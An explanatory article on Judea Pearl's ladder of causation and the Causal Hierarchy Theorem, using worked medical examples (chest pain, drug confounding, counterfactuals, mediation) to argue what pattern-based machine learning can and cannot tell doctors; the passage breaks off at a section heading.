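# Causal models and pattern-based learning: Judea Pearl's critique of machine learning and what it implies for medical diagnosis

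## Three kinds of question a doctor can ask of data

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what causes what, and when data are enough to do so. Judea Pearl, a professor of computer science and statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of its mathematics. Since 2018 he has argued that most machine learning has a limit that more data cannot remove. A system that learns only which things tend to occur together can't be used to work out what would happen if someone acted, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Doctors need to answer both kinds of question, as well as make plain predictions, often about the same patient.

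Pearl came to the subject through diagnosis. In the early 1980s researchers were building expert systems, programs meant to do the work of a doctor or a mineral prospector, and most of these used hand-written rules. Pearl found them brittle. He told Communications of the ACM that after a wrong answer, nobody could easily find the rule at fault. Probability was the obvious alternative, but the standard calculations grew exponentially with the number of variables. His solution was the Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable directly to only a few others, so that a computer can update the probabilities step by step. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) gives the example of a patient who returns from Africa with a fever and body aches. A Bayesian network would identify malaria as the most likely explanation.

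Pearl then turned from this work to cause and effect. During the 1990s he developed a causal calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of actions from data and assumptions about causes. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its 2011 Turing Award. The citation, reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl*, credits him with "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". *ACM Names Judea Pearl 2011 Turing Award Winner* (Gianchandani, 2012) lists medical diagnosis first among the applications.

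Pearl circulated his critique of machine learning, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, in January 2018. It argues that learning systems work almost entirely by statistics and so cannot be the basis of human-level AI. A revised version, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, appeared in Communications of the ACM in March 2019. Both versions list seven tasks for which Pearl says a causal model is necessary. *The Book of Why*, which he wrote for general readers with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, came out in May 2018. A revised paperback followed in October 2026, with a new preface and a summary of recent advances.

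### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic with chest pain. Her doctor wants to know how likely she is to have angina, the pain that comes when the heart muscle gets too little blood. The clinic has records of 1,000 earlier patients of about her age with the same sort of pain, and doctors later confirmed angina in 300 of them. Her estimated probability of angina is therefore 300/1,000, or 0.3. In symbols, this is P(angina | this pain), where the vertical bar means "given that one sees".

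Two variables are associated when seeing the value of one changes the probability of the other. If only 5% of all women her age have angina, then pain and angina are strongly associated in this clinic. The calculation doesn't use the fact that angina causes the pain, and would be just as valid if pain caused angina. Doctors and statisticians call P(disease | findings) the posterior probability of the disease, or the posterior for short. A differential diagnosis is a list of the possible diseases in order of likelihood.

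Counting works for one finding but not for two hundred, because no earlier patient will match the new one on all of them. For that many, developers use supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with its features (age, blood pressure, the trace of the heart's electrical activity) and a label, here whether the patient turned out to have angina. They then choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the function on the past cases, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. The result is a function that estimates P(label | features), which the doctor can apply to a patient who was not in the records. Pearl and Mackenzie compare the procedure to a statistician fitting a line through a cloud of points. On their account, a deep neural network does the same kind of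 thing with a far more complicated curve.

The doctor is also considering a drug and wants to know whether it would relieve the pain. Comparing patients in the clinic's records who took the drug with those who did not could be misleading. If doctors at the clinic mostly gave the drug to patients with severe disease, the treated patients may report more pain a week later even if the drug helped every one of them. Severity would then be a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other.

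The doctor needs to know what would happen if this woman took the drug, whatever reasons doctors had for giving it to other people. Pearl marks the difference with a new symbol. P(relief | drug) is the proportion of patients who got relief among those who happened to take the drug. P(relief | do(drug)) is the proportion who would get relief if doctors gave it to everyone. A randomized trial estimates the second quantity directly, because it assigns the drug at random, regardless of severity. Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the difference with the example that a person who sees smoke has reason to expect a fire, unless that person made the smoke.

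Then the woman mentions that another doctor put her on a migraine drug last week, one that narrows blood vessels. To ask whether the drug caused her pain is to ask whether she would be free of pain today if she had not taken it. This question is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. A trial of the migraine drug could show how much more often chest pain occurs among people who take it, but not whether this woman would have had the pain anyway, because nobody can run her week again without the drug.

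Pearl arranges the three kinds of question in a causal hierarchy, which he also calls the ladder of causation. The table presents his version, applied here to a patient.

| Level | Activity | What a person asks | Pearl's examples | The patient with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | What is the case? How should seeing X change my belief about Y? | What a symptom reveals about a disease; what a survey reveals about an election result | How likely is angina, given this pain? |
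| 2. Intervention | Doing | What will happen if I do X? | Whether aspirin will cure my headache; what would follow from a ban on cigarettes | Would this drug relieve the pain? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining, looking back | Why did Y happen? Was X the cause? What if I had acted differently? | Whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache; whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him; how things would stand had I not smoked for the past two years | Did last week's migraine drug cause the pain? |

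Each level has its own notation. Association questions take the form P(y | x), and intervention questions take the form P(y | do(x), z), where z is anything observed after acting. Counterfactual questions take the form P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

The levels are ordered this way because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Someone who could answer every counterfactual question about the migraine drug could also predict the effect of prescribing it and what the records will look like when doctors prescribe it in their usual way. Pearl claims that answers at a lower level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

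### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

The doctor or a statistician may still be able to learn about the drug from the clinic's records, but only by adding something the records do not contain. In Pearl's framework, this is usually a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from direct causes to their effects. The graph for the angina drug has three arrows: from severity to taking the drug, from severity to relief, and from taking the drug to relief. Pearl's own example has the same structure, with gender in place of severity.

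The graph's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows. Whoever draws this graph assumes that severity is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who gets relief. If richer patients get the drug more often and also recover better for other reasons, such as rest, the graph is wrong, and any estimate based on it may be wrong too. Pearl points out that the data would not reveal the error. This graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it makes no prediction that the records could contradict, and the estimate relies entirely on the judgment of the person who drew it.

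If the assumptions hold, the drug's effect is identifiable, meaning that the assumptions and the available type of data together determine it uniquely. The statistician can then compute it without a trial. For other graphs, the statistician cannot do this, however many patients the records cover.

A structural causal model has a graph and an equation for each variable. The equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that represents everything unobserved. Relief, for instance, might depend on the drug, on severity, and on how the patient's body absorbs the tablet. The equations have a direction. Changing the drug alters relief, but relief from another source, such as a hot bath, does not alter whether the patient took the drug. Ordinary algebra lacks this asymmetry, and Pearl complained to Quanta Magazine that it cannot express that an approaching storm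 makes the barometer fall and not the reverse.

Given the equations, do(X = x) is defined as replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving all the others unchanged. For a drug, this means removing the equation that describes how doctors choose whom to treat and putting "everyone takes it" in its place.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented population that shows how much the replacement can matter. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to some disease, which nobody can observe. The model has three equations:

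- Hypertension appears only in resistant patients, and in 95% of them.
- Doctors give a certain drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest.
- A resistant patient always survives with the drug and survives 70% of the time without it. A patient without resistance always dies with the drug and survives 30% of the time without it.

The drug does harm on average, even though 74% of patients who took it survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Its effect can be calculated by deleting the equation for the doctors' choices and setting the treatment for everyone. Only the 25% who are resistant survive if everyone takes the drug, compared with 40% of the population if no one does. The records mislead because resistance is a confounder. Doctors prescribe the drug for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so about three-quarters of those who take it are resistant,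 compared with a quarter of the whole population.

The same model can answer the counterfactual question of whether patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues keep the noise terms that fit those deaths, set the drug to "taken", and solve the equations again. They find that about 2% of these patients would have lived. The share is small because the drug can save only resistant patients, and few of those who died untreated were resistant.

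A supervised learning system with enough records from this population would correctly arrive at the figure of 74%. An insurer who wanted to know how many of the patients now on the drug will survive should use that number, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a reason to prescribe. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that the same gap exists for almost all structural causal models, where data from one level are not enough to answer some questions at the levels above.

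### Three views of what diagnosis needs

It is disputed whether any of this limits a machine that diagnoses, partly because Pearl's table includes a diagnostic question, what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, as an example of an association question.

Some argue that diagnosis still requires a causal model, because a diagnosis is a claim about what is causing the patient's findings, and a disease can be probable given those findings without causing them. The woman in the clinic may well have some narrowing of the arteries, as many people her age do, while her migraine drug is causing her pain.

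Others hold that prediction is enough for diagnosis. If a system reliably ranks the right disease first, they see no need for a causal model, at least until the doctor turns to treatment. Pearl concedes much of this. Near the end of his 2019 article, he writes that the theoretical limits of model-free learning "do not apply to tasks of prediction, diagnosis, and recognition", because interventions and counterfactuals play a secondary role in them. He also told Quanta Magazine that the achievements of deep learning were "just curve fitting", but added that he was very impressed, since no one had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

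According to the third view, a learning system can pick up causal knowledge without anyone giving it a causal graph. It might learn from text, because medical writing is full of statements about causes and reports of trials, or from its own actions, by trying things and recording the results. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place the second method, called reinforcement learning, at the level of intervention, and supervised learning at the level of association. Pearl directed his argument at systems that optimize some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data. People who hold the third view doubt that this describes a system whose data include a whole medical library.

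## Pearl's argument that associations cannot answer questions about action

Whether a medical library gets a system past Pearl's limit depends on which step of his argument it breaks. Pearl makes the argument in running prose and leaves some of the steps to the reader. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. A system that learns only by passively observing cases can learn, at most, how often each combination of values occurs. More data makes those frequencies more precise and does nothing else.
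2. Two different causal mechanisms can produce exactly the same frequencies and still differ in what would happen if someone acted.
3. If the frequencies are all a system has to go on, it will give the same answer whichever mechanism produced them. Where the mechanisms differ, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.
4. So nobody can rely on such a system to predict the effects of actions, however much data it has, unless something other than the data rules out the rival mechanisms.

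The same reasoning applies one level up, from experiments to counterfactuals. If two mechanisms can produce the same results in every possible experiment but differ in what would have happened to a particular patient, then a system that knows all those results still can't answer counterfactual questions from them alone.

Simple arithmetic proves step 2, and step 3 is close to a tautology. Step 1, however, is a claim about what learning systems are like. Anyone who thinks a system can get past the limit by learning from text or by acting has to reject step 1, at least for some systems. Pearl himself revised it in 2023 for systems trained on text.

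Pearl argued that a system's training objective makes no difference, "however noble or sophisticated", so long as it concerns only the observed data. He was answering a popular reply from 2018 that deep learning is more than curve fitting because developers try to avoid fitting the training data too closely, for example by checking the system's predictions on held-back cases. His answer follows from step 3. Accuracy, likelihood and error on held-back patients are all computed from data. If two mechanisms produce the same data, these measures are the same for both, so training gives no reason to favor either.

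Pearl narrowed his wording between the two versions of the article. In 2018 he wrote that "statistics-based" systems could not reason about actions. In 2019 he changed this to systems "based only on associations" and put the word "novel" in brackets before "actions". The added word matters because a shop that has doubled a price before could use what happened last time to predict the effect of doing it again, if market conditions were precisely the same. Usually they are not, since the shop had its reasons for raising the price when it did.

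### The same records from two different drugs

Suppose that half the patients in a set of records took a drug. Of those who took it, 80% recovered, and of those who did not, 20% recovered. For every 100 patients the records look like this:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take it | 10 | 40 |

In model A, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. Patients take it or not for reasons unrelated to their health, as if each had tossed a coin. If doctors gave it to everyone, 80 patients in 100 would recover, so P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.8.

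In model B the drug has no effect on recovery. Half the patients have a hidden trait, perhaps a habit of looking after themselves. All the patients with the trait take the drug, and 80% of them recover. None of the others take it, and 20% of them recover. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, the two halves would recover at the same rates as before, so P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as if nobody took it.

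Both models produce exactly the table above. Data from a million more patients would therefore let a statistician estimate the four numbers more precisely, but would not help them decide whether to recommend the drug.

The records do rule out some answers. Of every 100 patients, 40 took the drug and recovered, and ten took it and did not recover. If everyone took it, those fifty would presumably fare as they did. Anywhere from none to all of the other fifty might have recovered on the drug, so between 40 and 90 patients would recover in total. By the same reasoning, between 10 and 60 would recover if nobody took it. The table is therefore consistent with a drug that adds 80 recoveries per 100 patients and with one that reduces recoveries by 20.

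An effect can also exist where the records show no association. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model that amounts to four equal groups of patients. The first group takes the drug and does not recover. The second takes it and recovers, but would have done so anyway. The third does not take it and recovers, and would also have recovered with it. The fourth does not take it and does not recover, although the drug would have cured them. Half of the patients who take the drug recover, as do half of those who don't, so the drug looks useless. Yet if everyone took it, three-quarters would recover.

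Associations can fail to determine the effect of an action even when there are no hidden traits. Another of their examples has three variables in a row, which could be infection, inflammation and fever. Suppose infection is present in half the population, inflammation matches infection in 90% of people, and fever matches inflammation in 90%. If infection causes inflammation and inflammation causes fever, then infecting someone gives them a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of fever. If instead fever causes inflammation and inflammation causes infection, the observed frequencies can be exactly the same, but infecting someone leaves their chance of fever at 0.5. A doctor knows from biology which causal direction is correct, but could not work it out from these frequencies alone.

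This second example counts against Pearl's own earlier work. A Bayesian network that only summarizes probabilities could have its arrows in either direction. Bareinboim and colleagues quote Pearl as saying he once thought probabilities could express all human knowledge, even about causes, and that his research changed direction completely when he realized they could not.

### The same trial result and two explanations of a death

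Suppose researchers run a well-designed randomized trial of a drug for a deadly disease. In each arm, half the patients recover and half die. The drug's average effect is zero, and a larger trial would give the same result.

If half the patients in each arm of a drug trial recover, one explanation is that the drug has no effect, and the same patients would recover or die whether or not they took it. Another is that the drug saves half the patients, who would have died without it, and kills the other half, who would have recovered.

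If a patient took the drug and died, the probability that she would have recovered untreated depends on what the drug does. If it has no effect, the probability is 0, because she would have died anyway. If it saves half of patients and kills the other half, the probability is 1, because she must have been one of those it kills. Bareinboim and colleagues, who give this example, point out that such questions matter for deciding who or what is to blame.

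There are also models in between. If the drug saves some share s of all patients and kills an equal share, the probability that she would have recovered untreated is 2s, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The trial results are therefore compatible with every possible answer to this question, whereas the records in the earlier example confined the answer to a range.

The example works because no measured trait separates the two kinds of patient. If a gene determined which patients the drug saves, researchers could split the trial by that gene and see 100% recovery in one treated group and no recovery in the other.

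### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

These examples prove that information from one level can fail to determine the answers at the level above, but they don't show how often this happens. Bareinboim and colleagues call a level "collapsed" for a given model if information from the level below determines all of its answers. Level 2 would collapse to level 1, for instance, if every model that produced the same observed data also gave the same answers about interventions. They proved that the levels do not collapse for almost all structural causal models, a result known as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

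"Almost never" here means with probability zero. If someone picks a number at random between 0 and 1, the chance of picking exactly one half is zero, even though one half is a possible result. For a fixed set of variables with finitely many values, Bareinboim and colleagues represent each structural causal model by a finite list of numbers, the probabilities of all its counterfactuals. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points where a collapse happens have no volume, just as a line drawn across a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero chance of corresponding to one of these points.

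The "almost" is unnecessary between levels 1 and 2, because every model has a rival with the same observed data but different effects. If the variables depend on each other at all, one can build the rival by making them all depend only on a single hidden cause, as in a larger version of model B. If they don't, one can add a dependence that doesn't show in the data, as with the drug that looked useless.

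In exceptional cases, level 2 data can answer level 3 questions. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a drug, everyone who gets it recovers, and nobody else does. The trial would then also show that the treated patients would not have recovered without the drug. Few drugs produce such results. However, "almost all models" here means almost all mathematically possible ones, and nobody has shown that diseases are a random draw from these. A critic could argue that biology favors the exceptions, but that would be an assumption about mechanisms, which is compatible with Pearl's argument.

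Bareinboim and colleagues state that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. It applies to someone who has only lower-level data. In the example with the table, a trial would show whether the recovery rate under treatment is 0.8 or 0.5. A justified assumption that nothing affects both drug-taking and recovery would also settle the question, because the rate would then have to be 0.8. If the hidden trait were measured, a statistician could use back-door adjustment, one of Pearl's seven tools. Lower-level data may still be enough to answer some causal questions, but the theorem guarantees that they are not enough to answer all of them.

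It is harder to say where the assumptions should come from. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), a second paper by two of the theorem's authors, examines whether data could verify them. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable, roughly, if enough data would confirm it when it is true, with as low a risk of error as one likes. The paper proves that no assumption strong enough to infer counterfactuals from experimental results in general is statistically verifiable. This holds even when the order in which the variables occur in time is known.

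Under some strong assumptions, observed data alone are enough to recover a whole causal model. Ibeling and Icard mention a class of models where this holds, in which every effect is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. But a researcher who relies on this needs a reason to think the disease in question belongs to the class. Biological knowledge may well provide one. The theorem gives no reason to distrust such knowledge, but it does give reason to doubt that anyone can extract it from the records.

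### How much information is missing

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the gap between levels in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that could print the answers to a whole class of questions, given the answers from the level below. If the lower level fully determined these answers, a short program of fixed length would be enough.

One of Emadi's constructions is easier to picture with medical labels, which are not in the original. Half the population has a disease that switches on ten proteins and has ten symptoms. Each symptom appears only if the disease is present and a particular set of proteins is on. Everyone with the disease therefore has all ten proteins on and all ten symptoms, and everyone else has none. Hospital records would show only these two kinds of people, however many records were collected.

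A drug company now wants to know which symptoms would disappear if it blocked the fourth protein. That depends on which symptoms need that protein, which the records don't show. With ten proteins and ten symptoms, there are 100 yes-or-no facts about which symptom needs which protein. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, about a million trillion trillion, and all of them fit the records perfectly.

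In general, with m proteins and m symptoms there are n = 2m + 1 variables, counting the disease, and m² missing bits. That is about n²/4, so Emadi describes the gap as on the order of n². The description of the records stays the same short length however large n gets, because all the variables are on together half the time and off together the other half. Emadi also proves that if the arrangement is random, a system that learns only from such records has at most a 1 in 2 to the power m² chance of getting all the intervention answers right. Experiments that block each protein in turn would reveal the whole arrangement, so ten are enough, provided each is large enough to give exact probabilities.

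Diagnosis in this invented world is trivial because any single symptom identifies the disease with certainty. A system could diagnose every patient correctly and still be no use for choosing which protein to block.

Emadi finds a similar gap between experiments and counterfactuals. One construction in effect repeats the trial of the deadly disease for many separate drugs. Each drug either has no effect or has opposite effects on two halves of the population. Every possible experiment gives the same results regardless of which drugs are of which kind, so one bit per drug remains unknown.

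Emadi constructed these examples as worst cases, and real symptoms do not all appear and vanish together. If every combination of values sometimes occurs, the noise terms are independent, and the causal graph is known, the gap between observation and intervention shrinks to a constant. Hidden common causes can make the gap large again. In another of Emadi's families of models, the number of missing bits grows in proportion to n even when the graph is known.

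### Why a larger network does not help

A large neural network trained on a lot of data will not necessarily learn the equations of a structural causal model. Those equations are functions, and neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can come as close as one likes to any function within a very broad class. But this property does not guarantee that training will find the right equations.

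*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined this idea using neural causal models, which are structural causal models in which each equation is a neural network. The paper proved that the optimists are right about expressive power, because for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. It also proved that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still applies to neural causal models. A network large enough to represent model A is also large enough to represent model B, and both models get the same training score on the table of 100 patients, so making the network larger does not help it identify which model produced the data.

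Their remedy is to give the networks a causal graph. The procedure then trains two neural causal models on the same data. Both must fit the data and be consistent with the graph, but one is trained to maximize the drug's estimated effect and the other to minimize it. If the two estimates match, the effect is identifiable and the procedure returns that value. Otherwise, it returns failure. For the table of 100 patients, with a graph that allows a hidden common cause, ideal training would take the two estimates of P(recovery | do(drug)) to 0.9 and 0.4. With a graph that rules out hidden causes, both would be 0.8.

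Xia and colleagues tried this on simulated data from eight models, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap between the two estimates slowly closed in the identifiable cases but grew quickly and stayed wide in the others. They also trained a network without a graph on the four identifiable cases and treated the association it learned as the effect. The network's fit to the observations kept improving with more data, but its estimate of the effect was right in only one case, where the association and the effect happened to be equal.

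A more recent experiment shows how a standard test can miss the problem. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink color went along with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-back pictures. The researchers then edited single digits, producing pictures unlike any in the training data. On 26% of the edits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes. The answers from a rule based only on color would have differed just as often. Nobody could have discovered this from more pictures of the original kind, because shape and color always went together in them.

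Khanzadeh and colleagues could find out what each network was responding to by choosing edits for which the remaining explanations predicted different results. This took 13.6 edits per picture on average. The method assumes that the true explanation is among the initial candidates. When it was not, some of the resulting guarantees were worthless, and the procedure gave no warning.

The theorem also applies to newer systems that answer causal questions from observational data. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that takes in such data and answers questions at all three levels. If it gave a single number for the drug's effect from the table of 100 patients, that number could not be right for both model A and model B. If its answer fitted one model better, that would have to come from what the network learned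 in training about which mechanisms are common. That may be a sensible way to supply assumptions, and a user could improve on it by providing a known graph, which the network also accepts. How far to trust the answer then depends on whether the user's problem resembles the ones the network was trained for.

### "Curve fitting" and the Babylonians

Pearl's remark about curve fitting in an interview with Quanta Magazine was mainly a statement about the hierarchy, though it can sound like a sneer. He called curve fitting "complex and nontrivial", but said that however skillfully someone manipulates the data, the result stays at the level of associations. He added that it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are not enough to answer questions about intervention.

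Pearl was right about the mathematics. He also claimed in the interview that everything he saw in deep learning was stuck at the level of associations. That was a judgment about the field in 2018, and no theorem supports it.

Pearl told Quanta Magazine that all the machine learning of the time worked in "diagnostic mode", such as labeling a picture as a cat or a tiger, and that people doing such work had no interest in interventions. He was asking what would come next rather than criticizing machines that diagnose. His example was a robot scientist that could plan an experiment to answer an open question.

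Pearl ends the 2018 article by illustrating the same point with a contrast between Babylonian and Greek astronomy, which he takes from a 1961 book by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The Babylonians used patterns in their records to predict events in the sky, much more accurately than the Greeks did. The Greeks speculated about what was up there, imagining circular tubes full of fire with small holes through which the fire showed as stars. Yet the Greek Eratosthenes measured the radius of the earth, an experiment Pearl thinks would never have occurred to "a Babylonian curve-fitter".

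The comparison is weak evidence for the formal argument, since one episode in the history of science can't show what data do or don't determine. It fits better with what Pearl said about the robot scientist. People who think in terms of mechanisms have something to test, even when the mechanisms are wrong, as the tubes of fire were. The comparison also gives considerable support to the other side, because on Pearl's own account the Babylonians were better than the Greeks at predicting what the sky would look like.

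## The seven tools a causal model supplies

A theory about mechanisms is of little use in medicine unless someone can calculate with it. Pearl calls the procedure for doing this an "inference engine", and a computer could carry it out. The user supplies data, assumptions in the form of a causal graph, and a query, such as what the death rate would be if every patient took a certain drug.

The engine uses the graph and the query to derive an estimand, a formula for computing the answer from the type of data available. It then applies the formula to the actual data to get an estimate, with a margin of error. It also produces fit indices, which measure how well the data agree with the assumptions. If the query is not identifiable, no estimand exists, and the engine stops and reports failure.

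Before collecting any records, a researcher could therefore learn that a study cannot answer its question. Machine learning is still useful for estimating the quantities in the engine's formula. The formula might include the death rate among treated patients with a particular combination of two hundred features, and Pearl says that deep learning excels at estimating such quantities from sparse data. He objects that developers usually do this without a causal model to identify which quantity to estimate.

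Pearl lists seven tools for building and using such an engine. He gives each a paragraph or two, with little clinical detail.

### Encoding and testing assumptions

To test the assumptions in a graph's missing arrows, Pearl uses d-separation (the d is for "directional"), a rule for working out from the graph which associations should be absent from the data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of three ways of formalizing cause and effect, build the rule from three patterns:

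- **Chain.** Infection causes inflammation, which causes fever. Infection and fever are associated, but not among patients who all have inflammation.
- **Fork.** Smoking causes both lung cancer and stained fingers. Stains and cancer are associated, but not among people who smoke equally.
- **Collider.** Gallstones and pneumonia can each put a person in hospital. The two diseases may be unrelated in the population, but they are associated among people in hospital.

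The collider surprises most people. Suppose gallstones and pneumonia each affect 10% of the population independently, and everyone with either disease is in hospital and nobody else is. A patient without gallstones must then have pneumonia, while a patient with gallstones has only a 10% chance of it. A researcher who studied only inpatients might conclude that gallstones protect people from pneumonia.

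Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks a chain or a fork. A collider blocks a path by itself, and holding it (or one of its effects) fixed opens the path. Suppose a doctor draws a chain in which infection causes inflammation and inflammation causes fever. Among patients with inflammation, fever should then be equally common with and without infection. If 90% of the infected patients in this group have a fever and only 60% of the uninfected patients do, the graph is wrong, perhaps because infection also causes fever directly.

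Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because different graphs can produce the same frequencies. The reversed chain would also pass, as would a graph in which inflammation causes the other two variables. Wang and colleagues call such graphs Markov equivalent, and no test of this kind can distinguish them. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, like the one for the angina drug, can't fail the test, and Pearl has the engine report its fit index as "NULL".

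### Controlling confounding

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them with severe disease. Its doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

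Overall, 34% of treated patients died, compared with 26% of untreated patients. But the death rate was ten percentage points lower with the drug among both severe and mild patients. The drug looks harmful overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, who were already more likely to die.

Pearl's back-door criterion tells the statistician which variables to adjust for. A back-door path is a route between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, here from severity to the drug. A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. If severity is the only common cause, it is enough on its own, and the formula is:

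P(death | do(drug)) = P(death | drug, severe) × P(severe) + P(death | drug, mild) × P(mild)

This gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. So 25% of patients would die if everyone took the drug, and 35% would die if nobody did. The raw figure of 34% differs from the 25% only because it is weighted by the 80:20 mix of severe and mild patients among those who took the drug, instead of the 50:50 mix in the whole hospital.

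Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate less accurate. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a researcher who compares treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure after treatment will miss most of its benefit. Adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables, as in the example of the inpatients with gallstones.

If nobody has measured the confounder, the back-door formula doesn't help, but the statistician can turn to the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Depending on the graph, the rules allow the statistician to ignore an observation, replace an action with an observation, or drop an action that can't affect the outcome. The aim is to reach an expression without do(), which the statistician can then estimate from ordinary data. Wang and colleagues report that an algorithm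 built on these rules finds a formula for the effect of an action whenever the graph determines one. If the algorithm fails, finding a formula requires additional assumptions.

The best-known success of this method is the front-door formula. Imagine that an unmeasured gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, and that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Half of the population smokes. Heavy tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Cancer rates are as follows:

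| | Heavy tar | Little tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% |

The gene does not affect tar, so the statistician can read the effect of smoking on tar straight from the data. To estimate the effect of tar on cancer, the statistician adjusts for smoking by averaging the two rows, which gives a cancer rate of 16% with heavy tar and 6% with little. Combining these effects, the rate would be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6% = 15% if everyone smoked, and 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 6% = 7% if nobody did. In the raw data, 19% of smokers and 3% of non-smokers have cancer. Half of that 16-point difference is due to the gene, which the statistician has worked out without measuring the gene itself.

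### Counterfactuals

Pearl's third tool computes what would have happened to a particular patient. The woman with chest pain wants to know whether she would be free of it had she not taken the migraine drug. Suppose a structural causal model for women like her has two equations. The first sets the narrowing of the arteries equal to a background level, plus 20 percentage points if a woman takes the drug. The second says that pain occurs if the narrowing exceeds 70%. The background level is 30% in half of these women, 55% in three-tenths and 75% in a fifth, and it does not influence who takes the drug.

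The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction** uses what happened to update the unobserved terms. She took the drug and has pain, so her background level can't be 30%, which would have given her a narrowing of only 50%. The other two levels were in the ratio 3 to 2, so she now has a 60% chance of being at 55% and a 40% chance of being at 75%.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for taking the drug with "not taken".
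3. **Prediction** solves the model again. At a background level of 55% she has no pain, and at 75% she still has it.

The probability that she would be free of pain is therefore 60%. *On the Structural Basis of Conditional Ignorability* (Bareinboim and Plečko, 2025) defines every counterfactual probability this way.

This tool usually requires more than a graph, because two sets of equations can share a graph and give different counterfactuals. A partial assumption about the equations is sometimes enough. In a large trial of the migraine drug on such women, 50% of those who took it would have pain, compared with 20% of those who did not take it. If the drug never prevents pain in anyone, then it causes 30 of the 50 cases per 100 treated women, which is the same 60%. Wang and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, the trial would be consistent with any answer from 60% to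 100%.

Doctors could use such a calculation to judge whether a drug caused a side effect, and some researchers propose ranking diseases by a similar method.

### Mediation

Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers the rate of stroke from 18% to 8%, and doctors want to know how much of the reduction is due to lower blood pressure. If nearly all of it is, a cheaper blood-pressure drug might work just as well.

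In the trial, 80% of untreated patients have high blood pressure, compared with 30% of treated ones. Untreated patients have a 20% risk of stroke if their pressure is high and 10% if it is normal. For treated patients, the risks are 15% and 5%. The mediation formula combines the treated patients' risks with the untreated patients' blood pressure: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%. So the drug would reduce the risk of stroke from 18% to 13% even if it didn't change anyone's blood pressure, and the change in pressure accounts for the other half of the benefit, the further drop to 8%.

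The figure of 13% describes patients who take the drug but keep the blood pressure they would have had without it. Nobody can observe a patient in that condition, because the same patient cannot both take the drug and go without it at the same time. The formula therefore assumes, roughly, that a patient's blood pressure without the drug carries no information about what her risk of stroke would be if she took the drug and had any given blood pressure. A trial that randomized the drug would not test this assumption.

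Wang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback of full structural models. They calculate that for three yes-or-no variables, which could be severity, treatment and death, a model with independent noise terms imposes 104 more constraints than are needed to estimate the treatment's average effect. Most of these extra constraints are untestable in the same way. A doctor who only wants to know whether the drug works can avoid them by using a causal graph whose assumptions concern only interventions, but such a graph doesn't support the mediation formula.

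### New populations and selected patients
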